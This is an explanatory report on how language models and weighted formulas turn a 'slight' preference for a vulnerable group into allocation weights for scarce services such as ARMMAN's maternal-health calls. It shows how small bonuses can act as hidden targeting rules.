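# Slight preferences for vulnerable groups in AI allocation of scarce public services

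## What is a soft preference, and how does it reach an allocation system?

Public agencies and charities often have too few shelter beds, tutoring hours or phone calls from health workers for everyone who needs them. Many now use software to rank the people waiting and serve them from the top down. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes North American homelessness services that rank clients by predicted vulnerability, and public schools that rank pupils by their risk of dropping out.

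The people who run such a service usually also have views about who should be served a little sooner. A soft preference is an instruction to favour a group to a limited degree, without reserving the service for that group or excluding anyone. In the example "Slightly favour people who are hard to reach", the people who are hard to reach are the named group. A colleague would interpret that instruction using common sense, but software needs a number for how much to favour the group. Since about 2024, researchers have let language models, the text-writing programs behind ChatGPT and Gemini, choose that number. Whether a model or an official chooses it, the resulting preference is not guaranteed to be slight.

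### Scarcity and the cut-off

Suppose a helpline has eight clients and enough staff for three calls this week. Its capacity, the number of people it can serve in one round, is three. A program scores each client from 0 to 100 by how much a call would help: A 90, B 82, C 75, D 75, E 71, F 64, G 50 and H 40. A and B get calls, and C and D tie for the last one. The cut-off, the score of the last person served, is 75. E misses it by four points and, like H, gets no call.

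Moon and Guha describe the same mechanism for whole categories of people. In the category where the budget runs out, everyone has an equal chance at what is left. Everyone ranked above that category is certain to get the service, and everyone ranked below it has no chance. Capacity can be very small relative to need. In their worked example, which uses the shelter population of a large North American city in October 2024, permanent housing for 468 people covers 5% of those in shelters, a level they consider realistic.

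### Five ways to favour a group

Suppose D, F and H have no phone of their own, and the helpline's manager wants to favour such clients. The manager could do this in at least five ways.

| Device | Instruction | Who gets a call |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Call only clients without their own phone | D, F, H |
| Reserve | Clients without their own phone have first claim on one of the three places | A, B, D |
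| Points bonus | Add 5 points for clients without their own phone | A, B, D |
| Tie-breaker | Between equal scores, take the client without a phone | A, B, D |
| Soft preference in words | Slightly favour clients without their own phone | Open until someone picks a rule |

The reserve, the bonus and the tie-breaker give the same list here, but they guarantee different things. If D had scored 73, the tie-breaker would have had no effect, but the five-point bonus would still have put D ahead of C. If D had scored 60, the bonus would have helped nobody in the group, and only the reserve would have secured a place, which would have gone to F.

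The size of the bonus matters as much as the choice of device. With 20 points, the calls go to D, A and F, and B drops out. With 51 points, they go to D, F and H, the same people the eligibility rule selects, although nobody wrote an eligibility rule. A targeting rule is one under which group membership largely decides who gets the service. It is hidden when neither the people who gave the instruction nor the people affected can see it. The 51-point bonus would be hidden if the manager and the clients knew it only as "a small adjustment for phone access".

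Only the verbal instruction doesn't specify how strong the preference is. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) gives a typical case, in which a health planner asks a system to "prioritize elderly patients slightly more than younger patients" and will accept a marginal loss in overall results. The words "slightly" and "marginal" are the only indications of how much priority to give and how much loss to accept.

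### Three kinds of system

In the oldest kind of allocation system, officials themselves choose the features in a points formula and the points for each, so the strength of the preference is at least written down.

In a newer kind of system, a language model translates the official's sentence into a reward function, the formula that sets how much each person's good outcome counts. An optimiser, which is an ordinary mathematical program, then uses the formula to work out whom to serve. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this arrangement to public health in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*. Xiong and Tambe's variant keeps the organisation's existing reward function and has the model write only a bonus to add to it, because a formula written from scratch may lose what the old one did well.

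Language models can also pick the recipients directly, without a formula. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tests whether models allocating scarce medical resources show the disagreement and indecision that people show or settle on different strategies. A project with Ethiopia's Ministry of Health falls between the two newer kinds. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026), Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues give a language model experts' advice in plain sentences, and the model proposes how many health posts to upgrade in each district, without writing a reward function. A conventional algorithm then chooses the exact sites and keeps the population covered above a guaranteed fraction of the best achievable.

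### ARMMAN and the restless bandit

Much of the research on steering allocation systems with sentences uses one setting. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit for maternal and child health, runs the mMitra programme, which sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice timed to the pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and around 22% drop out within three months. Health workers therefore phone some of them to encourage them or sort out practical matters, such as what time the messages arrive. These calls are scarce. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports a capacity of 1,000 calls a week, while about 20,000 mothers enrolled each month, or roughly one call for every five new enrolments.

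ARMMAN and its research partners built a system, SAHELI, to choose whom to call. SAHELI treats the task as a restless bandit, a model for repeatedly choosing which few of many people to help while everyone's condition keeps changing. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler can play only a few machines at a time, and in the restless version, which Peter Whittle introduced in 1988, unplayed machines also change.

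Each week, a mother counts as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. Four probabilities give her chance of being engaged the next week from each of these states, with and without a call. Newcomers have no listening history, so SAHELI's designers sorted past mothers into 20 clusters with similar behaviour and matched each newcomer to a cluster by her registration details. The reward function assigns 1 to an engaged mother and 0 to any other, and these values are the same for everyone.

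Finding the best possible schedule for thousands of mothers is computationally out of reach, so SAHELI relies on a shortcut that Whittle devised. Imagine paying the planner a small reward for leaving a particular mother uncalled this week. Her Whittle index is the smallest payment at which the planner no longer minds either way:

W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call, λ) = Q(s, call, λ)

Here s is her state, λ is the payment, and Q is the total reward the planner can expect from now on, with later weeks counting for less. In effect, the index measures the expected gain from a call, so ranking mothers by it is different from ranking them by need. For a planner who looked only one week ahead, the index would be the mother's chance of listening next week with a call minus her chance without one. A mother with a 10% chance without a call and a 40% chance with one would have an index of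 0.30. A mother at 90% and 92% would have an index of 0.02, and so would a mother at 3% and 5%, however poor or isolated she was.

Every week the system ranks the mothers by index and lists them from the top until the calls run out. *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022) gives the sorted values from one real ARMMAN case, which begin 0.42, 0.39, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.19. With three calls, the cut-off would be 0.28. A soft preference enters through the reward function. If the mother at 0.23 belongs to the named group and her engagement counts 1.25 instead of 1, her index rises in the same proportion, to about 0.29, and she takes the place of the mother at 0.28. The 1.25 is the weight ratio, which is how much a good outcome for a member of the named group counts divided by how much it counts for anyone else.

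### From a sentence to a weekly list

*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) points out that equal rewards maximise the number of listeners and ignore each mother's circumstances. It also found that reward functions designed by hand can be even more unfair. A programme manager who wants to take mothers' circumstances into account might type "slightly favour mothers who are hard to reach".

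A translator, human or machine, must first turn the words into features, the recorded attributes of a person that the system can use. ARMMAN records age, education, income bracket, phone ownership, stage of pregnancy, number of children, language and preferred call time. It does not record whether a woman is "hard to reach", so the translator has to pick a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for the missing one. The proxy might be using a husband's phone, speaking a minority language or asking for calls in the evening, and each of these picks out different women. The translator then sets the weights, and might turn "slightly" into 1.1 or 2. The optimiser computes the indices and the ranking, and the health workers get a list of mothers to phone.

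People normally look at the two ends of this process and are least likely to inspect the features and weights in the middle. SAHELI produced its weekly list with no manual intervention, and an app divided the names among the health workers at random. The workers could open the records of mothers on their list, but the list left out those just below the cut-off. The research team compared the shares of different groups afterwards. Inspecting the features and weights would not settle much either. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward function can be judged only by the allocation it produces. A weight ratio of 1.25 has a small effect where the indices lie far apart, but it can amount to a targeting rule where they lie close together. This can easily go unnoticed, because the manager remembers typing "slightly"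 and a mother who gets no call has no way of knowing why.

*PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that would let health workers see more of how a preference affects who gets called. In the paper's example, a health worker types a preference for prioritising low-income and older mothers, without saying how strongly. Google's Gemini Pro proposes four reward functions, and a program simulates the calls that would follow from each. When queried again, Gemini selects the function whose results best fit the typed preference. The health worker sees the chosen function with charts of calls and engagement by group, alongside the same charts for the equal-for-all reward. The demonstration used anonymised data on 2,100 mothers and simulated 210 calls a week for 12 weeks.

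That comparison is useful because the chart would show a jump in low-income mothers' share served (the fraction of all places in a round that goes to a group) from a third to nine tenths. But somebody has to open the right chart, and a chart can show only what ARMMAN records. ARMMAN deliberately collects neither caste nor religion, so a shift between castes or religions would not appear. The paper demonstrates the tool but reports no trial with health workers.

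### What runs and what exists only in simulation

In a seven-week trial in 2021 with 23,003 mothers, bandit-based call planning cut the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. Phoning mothers in simple rotation cut it by 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), which covers the SAHELI project from its start in 2020 to its end in the summer of 2025, reports that the system went into live service in April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers.

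ARMMAN had a soft preference during those years for mothers with lower incomes and less schooling, but the designers left it out of the formula and checked the outcome afterwards. In the 2022 analysis, mothers with no formal education made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those called. Households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up around 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those called. The call list favored these mothers without any weight for the preference, presumably because the model predicted larger gains from calling them. If the predictions had shifted, the formula would not have kept the list in line with the preference.

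One of SAHELI's rules probably worked against mothers who are hard to reach. Before any ranking, the system dropped everyone who had not listened to any message for six weeks, because that group included wrong numbers, dead lines and women who were not pregnant. Because this rule decides eligibility, no weight in the reward function can bring back a mother it has removed. *Balancing Act* (2024), another simulation study of rewards written by language models, notes that mothers can also request a call by ringing a free number and hanging up, so a removed mother still has a way to get one.

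So far, researchers have steered the planner with sentences only in simulation. Behari and colleagues state that their system was not deployed at ARMMAN, and *Balancing Act* states the same of its method. Kim and colleagues also ran their experiments on simulated mothers, as did Xiong and Tambe. *Decisions and Deployment* (April 2026) mentions language-model steering only as research that grew out of SAHELI. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026), in its account of the last three months of 2025, describes only AI tools that are chatbots answering questions from mothers and nurse-midwives. In Ethiopia, Trabelsi and colleagues tested their method on data from three regions, but the ministry still chose health posts mainly through expert judgement and negotiation.

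## How does a language model turn "slightly" into a number?

The Decision-Language Model of Behari and colleagues was the first system of this kind for restless bandits. It used a first-generation Gemini Pro, which much stronger models have since replaced. The study is still useful because the team published its instructions, its reference answers and several of the functions that Gemini wrote, so readers can work out what weight "slightly" received.

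### Propose, simulate, reflect

A health official writes one sentence, for example "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution". The system puts it in a longer prompt that lists the yes-or-no features the function may use, such as "Ages 51-60" or "Speaks Marathi", and asks for one line of Python code that always scores an engaged mother higher than one who isn't engaged. The prompt doesn't include how many mothers have each feature, how many calls the health workers can make, or who currently gets the calls.

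Gemini generates two candidate functions. For each one, a program trains a planner by trial and error on simulated mothers, runs it, and calculates the percentage of engagement that came from each group. Gemini then compares both functions and their percentages and selects the one that better fits the instruction, a step the team calls reflection. The selected function goes into the next prompt as the best attempt so far, and the cycle runs a second time.

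The simulation used the listening records of 7,668 mothers from a seven-week ARMMAN study in 2022. Each run sampled 48 of these mothers at random, and the team repeated every instruction 200 times.

### A reference answer of 21 to 1

The team tested 16 instructions. All of them open with "While still prioritizing all", and all of them ask for a slight emphasis: slightly favour women who do not own their phone, slightly weight the lowest earners, slightly focus on Hindi speakers. To have something to mark Gemini's work against, the team wrote a reference function for each instruction and kept it out of the prompt. The 16 reference functions differ only in the group they name:

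reward = 0.1 × engaged + 2.0 × engaged × member of the named group

"Engaged" and "member" are each 1 or 0, so an engaged woman counts 2.1 if she is in the group and 0.1 if she is not, a weight ratio of 21. A planner using this formula would give up the engagement of twenty women outside the group to keep one member listening.

Behari and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.1 and 2.0, but they may have had a practical reason. A test of whether a sentence can steer a planner needs a target that differs visibly from treating everyone alike, and random variation among 48 simulated mothers might have hidden the effect of a ratio of 1.1. That would make 21 to 1 a sensible target for a technology demonstration, but it is a poor translation of "slightly".

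The form of the function also makes the ratio easy to overlook. If everyone gets a base amount *a* and the named group gets a bonus *b*, the weight ratio is 1 + *b*/*a*. A bonus of 2 on a base of 1 gives 3 to 1, and the same bonus on a base of 0.1 gives 21 to 1. An official who reads "plus 2" in the code has to divide by the base to see how strong the preference is.

Gemini was not given the reference functions, but its prompt contained the same numbers. The published sample prompt includes a worked example for an instruction to emphasise people who are both older and rich, which does not use the word "slightly". The example's reasoning concludes that only older, rich women should earn any reward, which would be an eligibility rule. Its code is milder, giving 0.1 for anyone engaged and adding 2 for those in the group. The only example Gemini was given therefore used a ratio of 21 to 1 for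 an ordinary emphasis, and nothing in the prompt showed how a slight one should differ.

This also weakens the test, because a model could reproduce the reference function exactly by copying the 0.1 and the 2 from the example and swapping in the right feature, without interpreting "slightly".

### The weights Gemini wrote

The functions printed in the paper give the following ratios.

| Group to "slightly focus" on | Function | Others count | Group counts | Weight ratio |
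|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Example before reflection | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| Oldest | Example after reflection | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Oldest | Side-by-side comparison, rejected | 3 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Oldest | Side-by-side comparison, chosen | 0.1 | 2.1 | 21 |
| Youngest and oldest | Example before reflection | 4 | 14 (older), 21 (younger) | 3.5 and 5.25 |
| Youngest and oldest | Example after reflection | 0.1 | 10.1 (oldest), 14.1 (youngest) | 101 and 141 |
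| Middle-aged Marathi speakers | Side-by-side comparison, rejected | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle-aged Marathi speakers | Side-by-side comparison, chosen | 0.1 | 3.6 | 36 |

The same instruction about the oldest women thus produced ratios from 1.2 to 21. Most officials would probably accept 1.2 as slight and reject 21. The result was worse for the instruction about the youngest and oldest women, where the ratio in the printed function rose from single digits before reflection to more than a hundred after it.

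The team picked these few functions from thousands as illustrations, so we cannot use them to estimate how often Gemini overshot. They do show that it could overshoot, and that reflection did not reliably prevent this. For the oldest women and for the Marathi speakers, Gemini compared a mild candidate with a strong one and chose the strong one. In a third printed comparison, for an instruction about "technical challenges" in reaching the phone, the two candidates favoured such different groups that their ratios cannot be compared. Behari and colleagues treat the choice of 36 to 1 as a good sign, partly because it is closer to the scaling of the reference function.

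The way Gemini searched for numbers may be part of the explanation. Behari and colleagues describe it as searching a grid of weights in which each step multiplies the last by a fixed factor, often ten. If the base and the bonus are both powers of ten, the ratio can only be 1.01, 1.1, 2, 11, 101 and so on. The grid has nothing between 1.1 and 2, where many reasonable readings of "slightly" would probably fall. Gemini did not keep strictly to such a grid, since its functions include 3.5 and 14, but a search of this kind would be expected to produce large jumps.

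The paper includes a proof that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can use this search to find the best point on the grid. The proof assumes that the model's evaluation of a function never gets worse as the function's weights approach the true ones. This assumption is hard to accept for "slightly", because the instruction does not supply a true weight and the model would have to detect from the simulated results when a weight has become too large.

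### Feedback without a baseline

The published results offer serious counter-evidence, because someone who judges by outcomes rather than formulas could say that the emphasis stayed slight. In the comparison for middle-aged Marathi speakers, one ratio was 18 times the other, yet the outcomes hardly differed. Marathi speakers supplied 83.1% of all engagement under the 36-to-1 function and 81.7% under the 2-to-1 function, while women aged 31 to 40 supplied 82.8% and 81.9%. For the oldest women, raising the ratio from 2.33 to 21 increased their share of engagement from 28.2% to 31.7%.

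But these percentages count all engagement, including that of mothers who would have listened without a call, while the planner allocates only the calls. In an example with 100 mothers and ten calls, half the mothers are in the named group, and each mother has a 50% chance of listening without a call and an 80% chance with one. If each half gets five calls, 26.5 mothers in each are expected to listen, so the named group accounts for 50% of the engagement. If the named group gets all ten calls, the expected numbers are 28 and 25, and its share rises to 53%. The feedback therefore changes by only three percentage points when the other mothers lose all their calls.

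Near-equal outcomes can also mean that the smaller weight already had the largest effect possible. If a ratio of 2 puts every member of the named group whom a call would help at the top of the list, raising the ratio to 36 changes nothing. The printed figures are as consistent with this explanation as with the harmless one. Counts of calls by group would distinguish the two, but the feedback Gemini received did not include them.

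Gemini also had no baseline. It read that women aged 31 to 40 accounted for about 82% of engagement, but not what their share would have been under equal rewards or how many of the 48 women were in that age band. An 82% share would be a slight emphasis if the band held 80% of the sample, but a very large one if it held 40%. Such figures show which of two functions gives the named group more, but not whether either gives it too much, so the larger share tends to look better even if the official wrote "slightly." Behari and colleagues expect health experts to monitor these same distributions in any real deployment and step in where needed, but the experts would lack the same information. PRIORITY2REWARD's equal-for-all charts provide the missing baseline.

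Women aged 51 to 60 account for about three tenths of the engagement in the comparison for the oldest women, which is hard to believe of a programme for pregnant women and new mothers. The age labels in the anonymised data may not mean what they appear to mean.

### What a score of 0.92 measures

The headline result of the study is a normalised score. The team let each planner allocate calls in the simulation, added up the reward according to the reference function, and placed the total on a scale:

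score = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

R is the planner's total, R_random is the total from calling women at random, and R_reference is the total from a planner trained on the reference function. Random calling scores 0 and the reference planner scores 1.

Gemini's functions averaged 0.92 over the 16 instructions with reflection and 0.85 without it. These averages are from the appendix table and match its sixteen rows, but the main text gives 0.93 and 0.87. The equal-for-all reward averaged 0.57. Reflection improved scores by a statistically significant amount on 8 of the 16 instructions, and 11 of the 16 ended at 0.90 or above. Having Gemini reason step by step before answering did not significantly improve the scores.

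The scores are good evidence that a sentence can move a planner towards a group that the sentence names. However, they measure closeness to the 21-to-1 reference and don't measure how slight the preference is. If a model had written 1.05 to 1 and the planner had made nearly the same calls as under equal rewards, the model would have scored close to 0.57. The study would have counted the most literal reading of "slightly" as a failure. A stronger language model would have had the same problem, because the scoring method causes it.

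The score is also hard to interpret because a function could score well without most of the intended features. For the women who do not own their phone, Gemini's functions after reflection contained on average only 17% of the features in the reference function, yet they scored 0.97. Behari and colleagues suggest, about another instruction, that the model may find substitute features correlated with the intended ones. With samples of 48 women, quite different functions may also have led to much the same calls.

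The instruction about the oldest women is similarly puzzling. It averaged 0.99 after reflection, yet the function printed as an example of that stage has a ratio of only 1.2. Either this example was unusual among the 200 runs, or a ratio of 1.2 to 1 was enough to produce nearly the same calls as 21 to 1. The second possibility is more troubling because it would mean that keeping a preference's weight small doesn't ensure that its effect is slight. The paper gives no scores for individual functions, so either explanation remains possible.

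### How other models read degree words

Gemini Pro's weights might have been a quirk of one old model and one unlucky prompt. Research on other models and tasks gives some idea of how widespread the difficulty is.

Words for probability are the best-studied case, and language models interpret them fairly well. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares several models with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of how people put numbers on words such as "likely" and "almost certain". The models mostly ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with people on the most extreme words. The numbers for "possible" varied most, as they do among people. No similar benchmark exists for words such as "slightly" in allocation decisions, where a model must estimate a quantity and also pick a number that something else will act on.

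Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested this step. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to divide working time among three tasks after reading that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation. Tabach also replaced "slightly" with nine other degree words and ran each version 30 times. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced an allocation of 50%, in every run at the model's least random setting. "Moderately" typically produced 45%, so toning the instruction down from "moderately" to "slightly" would have increased the allocation. "Drastically" and "dramatically" produced 70%.

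The results changed when the instruction also stated the current allocation (the starting level). When the starting level was 25% or less, the choice of word explained about 65% of the variation in the answers (measured by rank) and the starting level about 13%. Between 32% and 75%, the starting level explained 88% and the word less than 7%. At 75%, all ten words led to the same answer, 80%. At 89%, "slightly" produced a small increase, but with "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" the model declined to act in all 30 runs.

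Tabach studied one model in an invented task and had no human comparison, so people might distinguish the four weak words just as poorly. The experiment also lacked a version with no degree word, so we cannot tell whether the model chose 50% because of "slightly" or would have chosen it for any request for more. Even so, the contrast between the two set-ups is relevant to the Decision-Language Model. Haiku distinguished weak from strong words best when it was given the current level and had room to increase it. The Decision-Language Model's reward weights have no ceiling at 100%, but its prompt never told Gemini how calls were distributed at the start.

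The closest evidence on whether models overshoot when asked for a small change comes from a study of text rewriting. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, then asked models for changes of known size. The prompt said "slightly" for a change of less than 0.2 and "much" for one of more than 0.5. The team split the error into two parts, miscalibration and side effects. Miscalibration is how far the rewrite missed the requested change, divided by the size of that change. Side effects are the fraction of all movement that was along attributes the request did not mention.

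Larger models came closer to the requested size of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to 0.46 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Even the larger model typically missed by nearly half of the requested change. The measure does not distinguish too much change from too little, and the main results combine the "slightly" requests with the others. The study therefore supports the claim that models misjudge the size of a change, but it does not show whether they overshoot small ones. Chang and colleagues add that some error is unavoidable, because a model has no access to the range they assigned to "slightly".

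Side effects were harder to reduce. In the best model on this measure, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the median was still 0.72. A request for harder text also made the text more formal. Telling the model to change nothing else did not eliminate side effects. In an allocation system, an equivalent would be a preference for older mothers that unintentionally moves calls from one language group to another.

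Repeated attempts did help, provided that a program measured the error of each one and kept the best. With four attempts per request, the small Llama model reached a median total error of 0.40, against 0.43 for a single attempt by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. Gemini's reflection also chooses among several attempts, but by judgement. Chang and colleagues had a numerical target for "slightly", which the Decision-Language Model lacked.

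They also trained the small model on the measured error, which more than halved that error on a simpler version of the task with two attributes. This training covered both kinds of error. When the team rewarded only the right size of change, average side effects rose from 0.15 to 0.37. Training a model only to get the strength of a preference right might similarly increase side effects on groups that the instruction never mentioned.

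*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) offers further evidence by comparing methods for steering a model's output towards a concept at three levels of detail. Coarse steering usually worked without harming the quality of the text, but most methods performed poorly at the finest level. Adding "slightly" to the coarse request "favour older mothers" makes it finer in this sense.

### Training on noisy judgements

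The loop of simulation and reflection is slow because every candidate function needs its own simulation and the time grows with the number of mothers. It also depends on a powerful commercial model, which a charity with sensitive data may not be allowed to use. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a small open model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, to write a good reward function in one go.

The team started with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. For each of 190 instructions, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 20 reward functions, and a program simulated the calls that would follow from each function. GPT-4o mini then compared 50 pairs of functions per instruction by their simulated results, ten times per pair, which gave 9,500 pairs with a vote on each. No health worker took part, so the trained model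 learned GPT-4o mini's interpretation of the instructions.

Such votes are unreliable, since the instructions are ambiguous and the simulated results are hard to compare. The team's robust variant, DPO-PRO, allows for this by shifting each vote against whatever the model in training currently believes. If a fraction *q* of the votes favours function A, and the model already leans towards A, training uses a lower figure:

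q − √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

The setting ρ controls how heavily to discount split votes. With ρ at 0.1, a six-to-four vote for A counts as 0.445, which is mild evidence against A. A unanimous vote still counts as 1, so the model can become confident only where the judge was consistent.

The gains were modest. Kim and colleagues measured the reward that each method achieved according to human-designed functions from the Decision-Language Model study, which include the 21-to-1 weighting unless the team changed it. Ordinary preference training reached 5,465, the best robust variant 5,797, and the full loop of simulation and reflection, now with Gemini 2.0, 6,073. When the team deliberately flipped preference labels with a probability of 30%, the two trained models improved to 5,707 and 5,905. Kim and colleagues suspect that this unexpected improvement occurred because the original labels were already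 so noisy that extra noise kept the model from memorising their quirks.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same team, reported less stable results. The team trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o mini compare the resulting allocations with those from the functions in the training data. Without added noise, the ordinary method won 55% of the comparisons and the robust one 35%. With flipped preferences, the ordinary method won 45% and the robust one 64%. Robust training seems to help when the labels are poor, but may hurt when they are good.

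Neither version was designed to get the strength of a preference right, and the printed functions suggest that robust training does not change it. For the instruction "Prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", both training methods produced a function that gives 1 for any engaged mother and adds 3 for the youngest and oldest age groups, a ratio of 4 to 1. Both also added 2 for little schooling, which was not in the instruction. Only the ordinary method also added 1 for low income. For an instruction about midday calls, the robust method used a narrower time slot but kept the ratio at 4 to 1.

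Kim and colleagues describe these functions as more conservative, which is true of their choice of features. Neither instruction contains the word "slightly", so 4 to 1 is not a misreading of either. But if they did contain it, the method would do little to prevent a misreading. If the judge sometimes picks a mild function and sometimes a strong one, training won't make the model reliably favor either, and the model can still write a large number.

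## Why can a small bonus shut other people out?

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a service with 100 places, and half of them belong to the named group. A program scores everyone from 0 to 1 by how much the service would help them, and the two groups have the same range of scores. Without a preference, each group would get about 50 places. An official asks for the named group to be favoured slightly, so somebody adds 0.05 to the score of each of its members. Nobody can tell from the size of that bonus alone whether the preference will be slight.

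### One bonus, two outcomes

Start with scores that lie evenly between 0 and 1. The bonus moves the named group's scores to between 0.05 and 1.05. To find the cut-off *c*, count the people above it in each group and set the total equal to the number of places:

500 × (1 − c) + 500 × (1.05 − c) = 100

This gives c = 0.925. On average, the named group gets 500 × (1.05 − 0.925) = 62.5 places and the other group gets 500 × (1 − 0.925) = 37.5. The preference is noticeable, but both groups still get a substantial share of the places.

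If the applicants are much more alike, with scores spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, the bonus moves the named group to between 0.50 and 0.60. Half of that group, or 250 people, then score above 0.55, the highest score in the other group, so all 100 places go to the named group. The preference now works as a targeting rule, although the bonus and the capacity are the same as before.

More places would make the result less extreme. With 400 places, the first 250 go to the named-group members who score above 0.55. Below that score the two groups are equally numerous, so they share the remaining 150 places equally, which gives the named group 325 places and the other group 75.

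The bonus works partly by raising the cut-off for everybody. According to *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019), the new cut-off falls between the old one and the old one plus the full bonus. When scores run from 0 to 1, the cut-off rises from 0.90 to 0.925, which many people without the bonus can still reach. But if scores run only from 0.45 to 0.55, it rises from 0.54 to 0.58, and nobody without the bonus scores that high.

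An official who monitored only the overall result would hardly notice the difference. With the bunched scores, the average original score of the 100 people served falls from 0.545 without the bonus to 0.54 with it, a drop of less than 1%. A planner who had agreed to a marginal loss in overall results would accept this drop, even though one group had lost all its places.

### The condition for exclusion

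The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let each group have *n* people whose scores lie evenly across a range of width *w*. The bonus is *b*, which is no larger than *w*, and there are *K* places. Each group has *n*/*w* people per unit of score. The bonus lifts the top of the named group by *b* above the top of the other group, and the strip between the two tops contains *n* × *b*/*w* people. All of them come before anyone in the other group, which therefore gets nothing when

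K ≤ n × b / w

Any places beyond that number are split equally between the two groups until everyone in the named group has one. Until then, the bonus gives the named group a fixed lead of *n* × *b*/*w* places, which is 25 with the spread-out scores and 250 with the bunched ones.

| Places | Split with scores from 0 to 1 | Split with scores from 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 to 0 | 25 to 0 |
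| 100 | 62.5 to 37.5 | 100 to 0 |
| 250 | 137.5 to 112.5 | 250 to 0 |
| 400 | 212.5 to 187.5 | 325 to 75 |

The effect of a bonus depends on its size relative to the differences between people's scores, and on how scarce the places are. For example, giving one of two equal-sized groups a bonus worth a tenth of the whole range of scores shuts the other group out of any service that reaches 5% of applicants or fewer.

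The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) advises analysts to weight a criterion by both its importance and its "swing", the difference between the best and worst options on that criterion. In its example, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety but should give it little weight if all the cars are about equally safe. For the 1,000 applicants, group membership has a swing of 0.05. That is a twentieth of the swing in benefit when scores run from 0 to 1, but half of it when they run from 0.45 to 0.55. An official who picks 0.05 because the preference is only slightly important has not considered how much the benefit scores vary.

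Real scores rarely lie evenly across a range. A few people in the other group may have exceptionally high scores and get in despite the bonus, so the formula won't predict exact numbers. The scores around the cut-off matter most, because if many people have nearly the same score there, a small bonus reorders many of them.

A weight ratio, which multiplies scores instead of adding to them, behaves similarly. With scores between 0.45 and 0.55, a ratio of 1.1 lifts everyone in the named group who scored above 0.50, again 250 people, past the other group's best score. A ratio of 1.2 lifts about 458 of the 500, so for any capacity up to 458 it would produce the same list as a ratio of 21. The same effect may explain the puzzling score of 0.99 for the oldest women in the Decision-Language Model study.

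### Why the effect comes in jumps

An optimiser with a fixed number of places looks for the group of people whose weighted scores add up to the largest total. If anyone left out has a higher weighted score than someone selected, swapping the two raises the total, so the best list is always the top of the ranking. The named group's hundredth place adds to the total in the same way as its first, and the total contains no penalty for leaving the other group with nothing.

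The effect is most extreme when everyone would benefit equally. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-objective Optimization*, work through the mathematics with two quantities, *t* and 1 − *t*, that a planner wants to keep small. Here, *t* can stand for the fraction of places that the named group misses and 1 − *t* for the fraction that the other group misses. With weights λ₁ and λ₂, the planner minimises

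λ₁ × t + λ₂ × (1 − t)

If λ₁ is even slightly larger, the minimum is at *t* = 0 and the named group gets everything, while if λ₂ is larger, the named group gets nothing. Weights of 51 and 49 therefore have the same effect as weights of 99 and 1. When the weights are exactly equal, every split is equally good, so no choice of weights makes a split of 60 to 40 the only best one. If the formula penalised the square of each group's missed fraction, weights of 51 and 49 would produce a split of 51 to 49.

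The change is more gradual when people's scores are spread out. Each further place for the named group then goes to someone who would benefit less than the last person did, until the bonus no longer makes up for the lower score and the optimiser gives the next place to the other group. This is why the preference moved only 12.5 places when scores ran from 0 to 1. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions and are problematic when the shape of the trade-off isn't known beforehand, as is normally the case for an official who types "slightly".

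Even when scores are spread out, a bonus takes effect in steps. Gale and Marian (2023) developed a way to calculate how many bonus points would give disadvantaged groups a proportionate share of places, in *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking*. They note that the groups' shares change only when the order of candidates changes, so a small change in the bonus can have an arbitrarily large effect. One of their datasets has only ten possible scores, so large blocks of people are tied, and the groups' shares shifted sharply each time another block entered the selected set.

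Their results for New York schools are more reassuring. They used grades and test scores for about 80,000 seventh-graders in each of two years and selected the top 5%. Before any bonus, the share of low-income pupils was about 25 percentage points lower among those selected than among all pupils. The calculated bonuses reduced this gap to between one and two percentage points. The bonus for low income was a single point, and Gale and Marian suggest this may have been enough because pupils also received up to 12 points for attending a school with many poor pupils. Halving all the bonuses roughly halved the correction. In a large population with varied scores, then, changing the size of a bonus can change its effect almost proportionally.

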